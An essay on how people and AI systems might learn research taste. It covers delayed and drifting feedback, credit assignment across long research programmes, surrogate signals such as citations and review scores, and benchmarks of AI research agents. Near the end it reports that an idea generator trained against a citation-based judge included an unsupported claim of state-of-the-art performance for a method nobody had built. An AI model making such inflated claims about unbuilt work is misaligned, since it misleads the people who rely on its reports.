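capability = min(algorithm quality, computation) × computation

With 10 units of computation, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising quality from 10 to 100 has no further effect until more computation is available. A learner who observed only the immediate outcome would give the second improvement no credit, even if it later became essential.

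If their explanation is right, a model trained on the history of machine learning could learn to prefer ideas that improve with scale, without learning that this preference suits a period of growing budgets. Groups that worked under a fixed budget for years would provide better evidence, though they may also differ in skills and goals.

More computation can also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now obviously beat an LSTM. On this view, strategic taste matters most before that much computation is available, when a method that will later be hundreds of times more efficient has a modest lead or none.

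### The hardware lottery

The type of hardware matters as well as the amount of computation. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, and that a good idea can lose because it doesn't.

Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had worked out the main training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at the large matrix multiplications it needed. Graphics processors, originally built for video games, were good at them. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did comparable work with two ordinary processors and four graphics processors. Someone who tried deep networks in the 1990s and found them impractical would have been right at the time, but would have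 been wrong to conclude that they would stay impractical.

The Transformer suited the available hardware better. Sanderson and colleagues explain that it can process all the tokens in a passage at once during training, while earlier networks had to process them in order. This lets it use thousands of small processing units at the same time. Gundlach and colleagues count operations instead of hours, so their estimates leave out this advantage.

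Whether optimizers are compared using equal operations, data or time can change which one wins. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons that gave both the same amount of data. When both had the same training time, AdamW won on language, because Muon's own calculations took more than half the time in its standard version. The models were small, however, and Wen, Hall and colleagues cite work showing that good engineering can reduce Muon's overhead to under 10%.

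Hardware may explain why careful studies disagree. One study found that Muon lost to two other optimisers that do well with small batches, meaning little data per training step. Wen, Hall and colleagues, who got different results, suspect that the difference was largely due to hardware. They used 128 of Google's AI chips, which are efficient only with large batches, while the other team seems to have used between one and eight H100s, for which smaller batches may be preferable.

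One objection to the lottery metaphor is that hardware isn't drawn at random. Companies now design chips for neural networks because neural networks work, so successful ideas influence hardware as well as depending on it. An idea that suits the available machines is also more useful to anybody who needs a result this year. But designing chips for the methods that already succeed makes it harder to learn from outcomes, because rival methods will look worse on those chips than they would on chips designed for them. This confounding affects the whole field, so comparing papers from the same laboratory doesn't remove it.

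### The bitter lesson

If hardware keeps improving, a researcher might predict which ideas will benefit. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem.

Many chess researchers tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. The computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of moves. Sutton observed that built-in knowledge usually helps at first, so researchers keep returning to it, but that progress later levels off. In the invented example, these researchers are working to the left of the crossing point, and their projects end before computation gets cheap enough to reach it.

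The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same year in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity was still needed but had moved elsewhere. Convolutional networks, for example, recognise an object wherever it is in an image because people designed them to, rather than because they learned to from data. Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper as fast as it had.

Gundlach and colleagues' results support parts of both positions. The biggest gains came from changes that become more valuable with more computation, as Sutton would expect. But people designed the Transformer and worked out the better scaling rule, and without those designs the same computation would have achieved much less. Sutton's lesson is also hard to apply to a particular choice, because many general methods use a lot of computation and still fail. It gives researchers a reason to test how a method improves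 with scale, but usually doesn't help them decide which method to test first.

### Learning when the best choice changes

Drift affects more than the choice between architectures, and bandit theory gives a limit on how well any learner can cope with it. In *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) let each option's average reward change over time. From each choice to the next, they take the largest change in any option's average reward. V is the upper limit on the sum of these changes. They compare the learner with someone who always knows which option is currently best.

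One good strategy is to forget everything at regular intervals and start again. Suppose that a learner with K options makes T choices and restarts after every Δ of them. Ignoring constants, learning from scratch costs about √(KΔ) per interval. There are T/Δ intervals, so the total learning cost is T√(K/Δ), which is smaller when intervals are longer. But information becomes outdated within each interval, which can cost up to about ΔV, and this is larger when intervals are longer. Choosing the interval that balances the two costs gives a regret of about

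(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

Besbes and colleagues proved that no strategy can improve on this rate in the worst case. With two options, 1,000 choices and ten shifts of 10 percentage points (so V = 1), the formula gives about 126 lost successes, compared with about 45 if the success rates never changed. Under their rule, the learner would restart roughly every 110 choices. A researcher who faced the same total change over a career of 20 projects would have to restart about every eight projects, which is far too few to distinguish a success rate of 15% from one of 10%.

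An automated system has an advantage here because it can make more choices before the world changes. If the total change, V, stays the same, making eight times as many choices halves the average regret per choice. In a stable world, four times as many would be enough. Working for longer at the same speed may not lower the average regret, because V keeps growing.

When the value of lessons drifts, late feedback can lose most of its usefulness within a few years. Suppose the value of a lesson has a correlation of 0.7 from one year to the next, and each year's change is independent of earlier ones. Feedback that is five years late has a correlation of 0.7^5, or about 0.17, with present value. Using it to choose the better of two lessons gives the right answer 55% of the time, compared with 75% for feedback that is one year late. Collecting more five-year-old outcomes can't improve on this, because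 even perfect knowledge of the old value would predict the present one poorly.

The 0.17 figure assumes that none of the variation in value is permanent. If half of it were permanent and the other half faded quickly, the correlation could still be 0.7 after one year but would be about 0.5 after five. Measuring the correlation over a single year can't distinguish the two cases. Lessons about how to run a fair comparison are probably mostly permanent, while lessons about which architecture or dataset to use probably fade faster.

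Drift is also less harmful if it is predictable. A learner who knows that B improves faster with scale can revise its ranking as budgets grow, without waiting for new outcomes. To do this, it needs a record of how much compute each past experiment used, as well as which method won.

### Whether faster progress makes lessons expire sooner

The faster computing budgets grow, the sooner a field reaches a crossing point. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a field whose largest runs use 10^17 operations would take about 3.2 years to reach the crossing at 9 × 10^18, and the lesson that A is better would hold until then. If budgets grew 17-fold a year, the lesson would hold for about 1.6 years. If they stopped growing before the crossing, it would hold indefinitely.

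Better algorithms change the field too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, although its estimates range from no change to fiftyfold. At the sixfold rate, an idea with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 is worth less than five months of general progress. By the time a paper has three years of citations, the same capability would take less than 1/200 of the computation. The paper's lesson may still be right, because progress can build on old ideas without changing which of them are best.

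Progress makes lessons go out of date sooner, but it can also bring feedback sooner. In the example with a yearly correlation of 0.7, feedback that takes five years has a correlation of 0.17 with present value. If the field started changing twice as fast and the wait stayed the same, the correlation would fall to 0.03. If the wait also fell by half, the correlation would stay at 0.17.

The wait for results will probably get shorter for settings and small experiments, but it may shrink much less for research agendas. Faster progress could then improve experimental taste while making past outcomes a worse guide to choosing an agenda.

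## Assigning credit across a multi-year research programme

Even after the outcome of a research agenda is known, a learner has to work out which of the hundreds of decisions made over many years mattered. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, called this the credit assignment problem. A chess program that wins a game has made a vast number of decisions, and the win alone doesn't show which of them were good.

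Minsky described a machine that tried to write simple computer programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, and whenever one worked, it made each instruction in that program more likely to appear again. The machine took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because instructions are useful only in groups, and the machine credited them one at a time.

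He also considered giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, but thought this could work only if the decisions hardly depended on one another. The method is still in use. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes an algorithm that spreads a late reward evenly over every step. In research, an even split would give the choice of problem the same credit as the choice of plotting library.

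### Waiting for the outcome or trusting an estimate

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the credit assignment problem as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. The survey points out that as tasks grow more complex, each action affects a smaller part of the outcome.

In reinforcement learning, the outcome is usually the return, which is the sum of all later rewards:

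G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With yearly steps and γ = 0.9, a success in the 20th year counts for 14% of its full value, so a learner with this setting would rarely choose a slow agenda. A value estimate, V, is the learner's prediction of the return from its current position.

There are two basic ways to improve V. A learner can wait for the final outcome and move V a fraction a of the way towards it:

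V ← V + a(G − V)

Or it can take one step, make a new estimate V′, and learn from that:

V ← V + a(r₁ + γV′ − V)

Waiting gives an unbiased estimate, because the returns average out to the true value of acting as the learner did. But each return is noisy, because it also reflects everything that happened afterwards. Learning from the next estimate, V′, removes most of this noise, but any error in V′ passes back into V. For example, a researcher who wrongly believes that good reviews predict lasting influence will think a project is going well whenever its reviews are good, and will credit the decisions that led to them.

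Learning from estimates can also be very slow. In the simplest version, the first success of a five-step programme changes only the estimate for the last step, and it takes five completed programmes for the reward to affect the estimate for the first step. If a is 0.1, five successes in a row raise that estimate by only 0.001% of the reward.

Many algorithms mix the two approaches. According to *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), most of them assume that recent decisions deserve more credit than earlier ones. That is a poor assumption for research, where the choice of problem comes first.

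### One outcome for five decisions

Suppose a research programme involves one major decision a year for five years, and each is equally likely to be good or bad. The programme's chance of success is 10% plus 16 percentage points for each good decision, so it ranges from 10% to 90% and averages 50%.

Suppose the programme succeeds. The chance of success averages 58% when the second decision is good and 42% when it is bad, so the success raises the probability that the second decision was good from 50% to 58%. It does the same for the other four decisions, so the learner can't tell from it which ones to repeat. The outcome provides about 0.02 bits of information about the second decision. At that rate, a learner would need 54 programmes, or 270 years of work, to collect one bit.

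Someone who knew the chance of success at every stage could do much better. Suppose the second decision was bad and the other four were good.

| Stage | Chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | – |
| Year 1: good decision | 58% | +8 |
| Year 2: bad decision | 50% | −8 |
| Year 3: good decision | 58% | +8 |
| Year 4: good decision | 66% | +8 |
| Year 5: good decision | 74% | +8 |
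| Programme succeeds | 100% | +26 |

The last column divides the credit correctly. The second decision gets a penalty even though the programme succeeded, and the final 26 points came from luck.

### Moving a late reward to earlier steps

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that tries to learn the last column of that table. A neural network uses the record of a finished attempt to predict the final return at every step. The algorithm then rewards each step by the change in the prediction. If the network's final prediction is wrong, the algorithm adds the difference between the actual and predicted return at the end, like the 26 points of luck. The total reward for each attempt therefore stays the same, so the best strategy is still the best even when the network divides the credit badly.

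One test of RUDDER resembles the choice between safe papers and a risky agenda. An agent can run away from a bomb and collect a small reward for each step, or walk towards it and take a small penalty for each step, with a 50% chance of a large reward at the end. RUDDER learned the better strategy faster than the older methods at every delay, and its lead grew rapidly as the delay got longer. But on 52 Atari games, RUDDER finished with higher scores than a standard algorithm on 29 and lower scores on 23, with the clearest gains in games with long delays.

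RUDDER needs many completed attempts, a record of the agent's action at each step, and patterns that recur across attempts. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that it has trouble with very long sequences and can create misleading rewards.

Research programmes meet these conditions poorly, because few have finished and papers rarely record the decisions behind the work. A network that predicts success can also rely on fame and budgets, so redistributing the reward addresses delay but doesn't remove confounding.

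### Rerunning from a decision

A more direct way to judge the second decision would be to go back to the end of the first year and try both options. In the example, the programme would succeed 66% of the time with the good option and 50% with the bad one. If a coin toss settled ties, one run of each would identify the better option only 58% of the time. Ten runs of each would do so 77% of the time, and a hundred runs 99%. Reruns are therefore informative mainly because they can be repeated, whereas an ordinary programme faces its second decision only once.

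AI agents often attempt the same task many times, which produces something close to these reruns. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns records of such attempts into a benchmark of 502 questions. In each question, a model sees the record up to a decision fork, where the agent could go in either of two directions, and must pick the one that led to the better outcome. The records came from 2,677 attempts at software engineering tasks and 1,132 at AI research tasks.

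In one research task, an agent had to repair a language model after someone had corrupted the table that turns words into numbers. One attempt retrained only the table, and another multiplied the whole table by different constants. Retraining brought the loss down to 7.4, while the best constant reached only 10.1.

Pan and colleagues found forks in two ways:

- *Parallel attempts* (172 questions): two attempts reached an equivalent point and then diverged, and one ended with a better result.
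- *Detours* (330 questions): a single attempt went in one direction, failed, and recovered by going in another.

Only the parallel attempts resemble reruns, because in a detour the agent never finished the abandoned direction and chose the new one after learning from the failure.

A language model proposed 4,657 forks and then rejected most of them, for example because a crash or luck explained the difference in outcome. Four other models checked the rest. They removed questions that all four could answer from the wording of the options alone, and kept only those where all four agreed with the answer after seeing the full record. About 11% of the forks remained.

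These checks don't fully separate good decisions from lucky ones. In the final check, the four models used the recorded scores to pick the option that had produced the better outcome. They weren't asked whether the decision had caused that outcome, so a sensible choice that failed through bad luck could be counted as a mistake. Two human reviewers agreed with the answers in 170 of 172 clear judgments, but they had also seen the outcomes.

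### What models get right, and what training adds

A model gets credit for a question only if it chooses correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing scores 25%. The best of 14 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. It may have had an advantage, because Pan and colleagues also used it to write the questions.

Accuracy depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appeared. The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible at the fork, but 21.0% when the answer became clear only after substantial further work. Increasing reasoning from the lowest to the highest setting hardly helped, lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 0.2 points and raising a smaller model's by 2.2. If the record before a fork contains little evidence about which direction is better, longer reasoning can't supply it.

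Training helped more. Pan and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model the correct answers and had it write out its reasoning, then trained a copy to reproduce that reasoning without seeing the answers. On software tasks it had not trained on, the copy's score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%.

They also tested whether better judgments led to better work. An agent solved 14.6% of 41 software tasks without advice, 39.0% with correct advice at every fork, and 33.7% with the trained model's advice. The trained model's advice produced 78% of the gain from correct advice, although the model chose the right direction only about 62% of the time when it saw the options in a single order. Some of the benefit may have come from warning the agent that a decision was coming. Randomly chosen advice would have tested this, but none of the three conditions used it.

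*Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores research decisions against written rules instead of outcomes, on the grounds that a final result doesn't show which choices were appropriate. A small model trained on the paper's cases chose the rules' answer 89.4% of the time. This method gives clean feedback on every decision, but it teaches a learner only to follow the rules. When another model answered 60 cases from an earlier version without seeing the rules' answers, it agreed with them on only 15.

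Automated researchers could extend Pan and colleagues' method to projects that last days or weeks by saving the project's state at each major decision and running both options several times. This is not possible for a multi-year agenda, because a laboratory runs it only once.

### Who earned the 2012 ImageNet result

The history of neural networks shows how hard it is to assign credit over decades. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which trains networks with several layers by working out how much each connection contributed to an error. By the end of the 1980s, Yann LeCun and colleagues were using it to train networks that read handwritten postcodes. But rival methods did as well or better on many other tasks, and by the early 2000s most machine learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks.

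In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to name the main object in a photograph. Their error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. The network learned from 1.2 million labelled images on two graphics processors.

The team could assign credit for some of its own decisions by changing one and training again, which took less than a week. Removing any of the middle layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Nobody could test the older decisions this way. Fei-Fei Li's group had started building the ImageNet dataset in 2007, when many researchers were working on better algorithms instead. Nvidia had made its graphics processors easier to program that same year. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had supported Hinton's group since 2004, when neural networks were unfashionable.

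Some of the progress along the way mattered less than it first seemed. In 2006 Hinton and colleagues revived interest in deep networks by training them one layer at a time on unlabelled data, but the 2012 network didn't use this technique. The technique may still deserve credit for attracting people and money to the field, which a learner that looked only at the winning system would miss.

If the result needed the algorithm, the data and the hardware, then removing any one of them would have prevented it. Giving each full credit for that reason would assign 300% in total. Crediting each ingredient with the increase it caused in the chance of success avoids this, but the credit then depends on the order in which the ingredients arrived. Suppose each had an independent 20% chance of becoming available. The chance of success starts at 0.8%. The first ingredient to arrive raises it to 4%, the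 second to 20% and the last to 100%, so the first gets about 3 percentage points of credit and the last gets 80.

This unequal division is useful to someone deciding what to do next, because supplying the last missing ingredient is worth more than supplying the first. But it is a poor guide to whether the people who worked on neural networks in 1990 had good taste. That depends on whether they had good reason to expect the data and hardware or just benefited from the hardware lottery. We can't settle this from histories of the field alone, because they seldom cover people who persisted just as long with ideas that never worked.

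### When to give up on a programme

Philosophers of science argued about the same problem in the 1970s. Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme instead of a single theory. A programme has a core of assumptions that its supporters protect by adjusting less central ones. Lakatos called it progressive if the adjustments keep predicting new facts and some of the predictions come true, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict correctly that a comet would return in 1758. He called it degenerating if the adjustments only explain away facts that others have found.

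This rule gives a learner feedback long before a programme ends. Paul Feyerabend objected that it has no practical force without a time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, and if waiting a little for that is reasonable, waiting a little longer may be too. In 1815, for example, William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight, about 35.5, seemed to refute this for a century, until physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with nearly whole-number weights.

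Lakatos accepted that sticking with a degenerating programme can be rational if its supporters admit its poor record and the risk they are taking. Journals and funders could still turn them away. Feyerabend thought this left no rule for the individual scientist.

A simple calculation supports parts of both positions. Suppose a new programme has an even chance of being sound. A sound programme has a 10% chance each year of making a new prediction that comes true, and an unsound one has none. After ten years without a success, the chance that the programme is sound falls to 26%, and after 20 years to 11%. It never reaches zero, so the record alone gives no date for stopping, as Feyerabend argued. But the programme becomes less promising with each year that passes without a success, and a researcher should leave once another programme looks better. However, nobody knows the yearly rate for a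 new kind of programme. If it were 3% instead of 10%, a programme with no success after 20 years would still have a 35% chance of being sound.

### Longer evaluation periods

Funders set time limits whether or not philosophers can justify them. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway, knowing his funding would stop if he had no strong results by the next review. He got strong results within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

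*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tells this story and tests whether more patient funding changes what scientists do. It compares biomedical scientists who became Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators between 1993 and 1995 with winners of early-career prizes, who depended mainly on NIH grants.

| | Howard Hughes | Typical NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Period before review | Five years, usually renewed at least once | Three years |
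| What it funds | A person, who can change direction | A project with set goals |
| After early failure | A lenient first review, and two years of funding after a termination | Renewal is unlikely |
| Feedback | Detailed | Limited |

The institute ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remaining ones at the second. Scientists' recent achievements had a clear effect on their chances of keeping their appointments only at the second review.

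The institute had chosen exceptional people, so simply comparing them with other scientists would overstate the effect of an appointment. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso therefore gave more weight to prize winners with similar records before the appointments, and compared how much each group's output changed. They estimate that the appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their earlier work. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they took bigger risks, since better selection alone would not easily explain the additional failures.

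The study can't show how much of this came from the longer evaluation period. Investigators also had more money, more freedom and better feedback, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Prestige probably explains little, since the earlier study found that these appointments only slightly increased citations to papers written beforehand. The institute may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new.

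For the first three years after the appointments, the two groups' output was almost the same, and a clear gap opened only after four or five. A funder that reviewed the scheme on a three-year cycle would have concluded that it made no difference.

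## When a near signal can stand in for a distant outcome

A three-year review would have missed the effect of the Howard Hughes appointments unless some earlier signal could have stood in for the later papers. Medical researchers have the same problem when deaths may take years to occur, so they often measure something quicker, such as tumour size, and call it a surrogate. Statisticians have worked out what makes a good surrogate, and a high correlation with the final outcome isn't enough.

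### Prentice's condition

*Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for testing surrogates, traces the formal theory to the statistician Ross Prentice. His main condition is that once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, then

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and the treatment's effect on the surrogate must change the average outcome. Roughly, every path from the treatment to the outcome has to run through the surrogate.

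Suppose a drug makes irregular heartbeats less common but also harms the heart in another way (the figures are invented).

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an irregular heartbeat | 50% | 20% |
| Deaths among those patients | 10% | 15% |
| Deaths among the other patients | 4% | 9% |
| Deaths overall | 7% | 10.2% |

An irregular heartbeat predicts death in both columns, so the correlation is real. Someone who knew only the death rates without the drug would expect it to cut deaths from 7% to 5.2%. Instead it raises them to 10.2%, because treated patients die more often than untreated patients with the same heartbeat. The total effect is the sum of the effect through the surrogate and the effect through other paths:

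(−0.30 × 6) + 5 = +3.2 percentage points.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats and won approval before later trials showed that it significantly increased cardiac deaths. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

A surrogate can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both it and the outcome. If a laboratory's skill leads to both good reviews and lasting work, hiring a professional editor might raise its review scores without making its research more valuable. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that data can satisfy Prentice's criteria even when the treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't cause its effect on the outcome. Comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is different from setting that value by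 experiment. Perhaps partly for such reasons, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

In research, most correlations between early signals and later success come from people who weren't trying to maximise the signal. Training a learner to raise the signal is more like giving patients a drug than observing them, so the correlation may not hold.

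### Combining several early signals

A single early signal rarely captures all the ways a treatment affects a long-term outcome, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several in *The Surrogate Index*. They use older data, in which the long-term outcome is known, to learn how to predict it from the early signals. They then apply the prediction to everyone in a new experiment and estimate the long-term effect as the difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

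Suppose that among old papers, each early citation from a paper's own field came with three later citations, and each early citation from another field came with eight. A new way of choosing projects brings two more early citations per paper from its own field and one fewer from other fields. The early count rises by one, but the index, which uses those ratios to predict later citations, falls by two (2 × 3 − 1 × 8 = −2). The count and the index would therefore support opposite decisions about adopting the new method.

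*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. Each is doubtful for research:

- *Unconfoundedness*: no hidden factor affects both who gets the treatment and how well they do. Random assignment ensures this, but laboratories don't choose projects at random.
- *Surrogacy*: Prentice's condition holds for the early signals taken together, along with what was known beforehand.
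- *Comparability*: the signals predict the outcome equally well in the old data and the new experiment. Drift breaks this assumption.

When the assumptions hold, the index can work well. In a job training experiment in California, Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the long-term outcome, equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many participants. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked an index against a company's actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment's effect. But policies that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

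Those outcomes were of the same kind as the early signals, employment and revenue, but measured later. Internet companies also use an even simpler version, estimating the long-run effect on a metric from the early effect on the same metric, sometimes after scaling it up or down. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls this an autosurrogate. Judging a research programme by its two-year citations is much the same, except that the programme's long-run value includes more than citations.

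### Three early signals in research

A small experiment, a review score and a two-year citation count each miss at least one path to long-run value.

| Signal | A path it misses | A way to raise it without adding value |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | The method gains most of its advantage at a large scale | Tune the new method more than its rival |
| Review score | Someone reuses the work for a purpose the reviewers could not foresee | Add the experiments reviewers like to see |
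| Two-year citation count | The work has few uses until another invention arrives | Write a survey or join a crowded topic |

The small experiment is the best of the three when the goal is a better score on a somewhat larger model. Small runs picked the better dataset for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. But the larger model's score is only a signal of whether the research was worth doing. Each signal can miss some of the ways the research affects the outcome it stands in for, and evidence that small runs predict the larger model's score doesn't show that the score predicts the value of the research.

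Combining the three signals would help when one detects value that another misses. For example, a high citation count could raise the combined score of a useful dataset that reviewers found dull. But Anderson's microscopy method would probably have scored poorly on all three in the 1950s, in which case no weighting of them could have given it a high score.

### A judge trained on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses citations as the signal, training a language model called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers has more. Each of the 720,341 training pairs contains papers from the same subfield and about the same time, and about five in six pairs are from physics. The model reads both papers' titles and abstracts, then writes several answers, each of which gives reasoning and chooses a paper. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and training makes answers that score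 above the group's average more likely. The reasoning isn't graded, so the model has to learn which considerations help from the scores for its choices.

On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, training raised the larger model's accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1%. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper with the pair shown in both orders. The training data ended in 2024, and the improvement also appeared on papers published after the underlying models' release, so it can't all come from remembering which papers did well.

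However, the pairs were easier to judge than most choices. In computer science and physics, the more-cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. If these were the third of all pairs with the widest gaps, and if the judge's scores and the logarithms of citations are normally distributed, an accuracy of 83% on these pairs would correspond to about 69% on randomly chosen ones, or a correlation of about 0.55 between the scores and the logarithms.

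The citations were also counted early, on 22 July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 19 months old. Among computational linguistics papers, citations one year after publication had a correlation of 0.64 with citations seven years after it. If the judge's choices were related to later citations only through early ones, their correlation with later citations would be 0.55 × 0.64, or about 0.35, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 61%.

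This may be too pessimistic, because the judge also trained on older papers with much longer citation histories. It scored 82.7% on pairs from that period. But a language model may have been trained on later papers that describe the older ones as influential. Such hindsight could partly explain why GPT-5.4, with no special training on citations, scored 81.6% on the same test. Testing on new papers would rule out hindsight, but their outcomes have not matured yet.

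Training on citations also made the judge better at predicting review scores and online attention. This shows that it learned something more general than citation counts, though part of what it learned may be what attracts notice. The review test was easy because it paired papers near the top of each year's ratings with papers near the bottom, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

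### Idea generators and circular evaluation

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses such a judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. For 81.5% of the papers, a panel of three other language models preferred the ideas the larger Thinker wrote after training to those it wrote before.

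In a control condition, the judge was an ordinary model without citation training, and the resulting generator still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against any language-model judge, and the citation data added 8.5 percentage points (12.5 on later papers). Nobody carried out the ideas, so the evaluation measures only other models' judgments of them.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, try to make this sort of evaluation less circular. They sampled 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and sorted them into five levels by citations per year, from almost none to at least 40. A language model extracted each paper's goal and idea, leaving out the results, and a reward model learned to predict the citation level from them. It predicted the exact level 48% of the time, compared with 28%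 for GPT-5 without training, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the actual levels. The sample contains a far larger share of highly cited papers than the literature does, which makes ranking easier.

Kale and colleagues then trained an idea generator against this reward model, with several precautions:

- The reward model and the generator learned from separate halves of the papers, so the generator couldn't score well just by repeating ideas the reward model had memorised.
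- Three other models did the final evaluation, instead of the reward model.
- The evaluators compared each generated idea with the idea in a real paper that had the same goal. One of the scores gave more weight to goals whose real paper was highly cited.

By majority vote, the three evaluators judged 51.7% of the trained generator's ideas impactful, compared with 30.7% for the untrained model and 26.6% for a model that had only learned to imitate real papers. Their individual approval rates for the trained generator's ideas varied widely, from 19.9% for GPT-5.1 to 81.8% for GPT-4.1, but all three ranked the trained generator first.

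These precautions make it unlikely that the generator merely exploited quirks of one reward model. But they don't connect the new ideas to any outcome, because only the real papers have citations. One printed example also suggests that the generator learned to sound successful. The generator's idea for detecting fake faces includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two datasets, though nobody had built the method.

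In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn about unsupported claims of this kind and have another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before scoring it. Their results also give a reason to distrust a panel of language models. Three language models and two doctoral researchers rated the same 2,000 ideas, and Gu and colleagues trained a separate model to imitate each rater. The model trained to imitate Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted Gemini 3.7 Flash's preferences 91% of the time, but the two researchers' preferences only 54% and 46% of the time. The models trained to imitate the researchers each predicted the other researcher's preferences about 75% of the time. Two people are a small sample, but the results suggest that agreement among three language models may be closer to one independent opinion than to three.

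### Predicting what a field does next

*IdeaTaste* replaces the judges' opinions with a comparison to papers that people later wrote. Its agents could search only papers published up to the end of 2025, in four areas of computer science. A language model compared their proposals with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026, looking separately at the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Features that human papers rarely share counted for more. The benchmark's "human level" is how well the 2026 papers match one another.

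The agents reached 26% of the human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. Each group of agents wrote only 300 proposals, while the largest area had 5,188 human papers, so the difference in count could explain some of the gap. But when two of the models wrote as many proposals as there were papers, their scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

Agents matched human papers on the problem and motivation far more often than on the approach. *IdeaTaste* concludes that finding directions is less of a bottleneck than turning them into concrete approaches, which would be surprising if strategic taste is the hardest part of research to learn. However, choosing directions still looks like a weakness, because the agents covered most of a field's directions only when the experimenters assigned them topics. In automated research, the human papers covered 200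 tasks. One model's agents covered 192 when they had assigned topics and could see one another's proposals, but only 36 when they chose freely.

Matching the field is also a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model tested, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from human reviewers. *IdeaTaste* treats matching as a measure of agreement rather than merit.

To find out whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, 11 reviewers assessed 192 proposals and papers without being told which was which. They rated expected success on a scale from 0 to 100. Unmatched proposals scored 47 and unmatched human papers 72, while matched proposals scored 54 and matched human papers 69. This is some evidence that agents usually depart from the field because their ideas are weaker. But the reviewers recognised 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which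 may have lowered the scores. The human ideas were also a selected group, because many failed projects never become papers.

### Learning from tens of thousands of experiments

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests a more direct source of feedback in an online exchange titled *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*. He proposes training AI systems to predict the results of tens of thousands of small and large experiments. People can't practise on that scale, but an AI system could, and it would get "relatively clean outcomes based feedback". The system could then use its predictions to decide which experiments are worth running.

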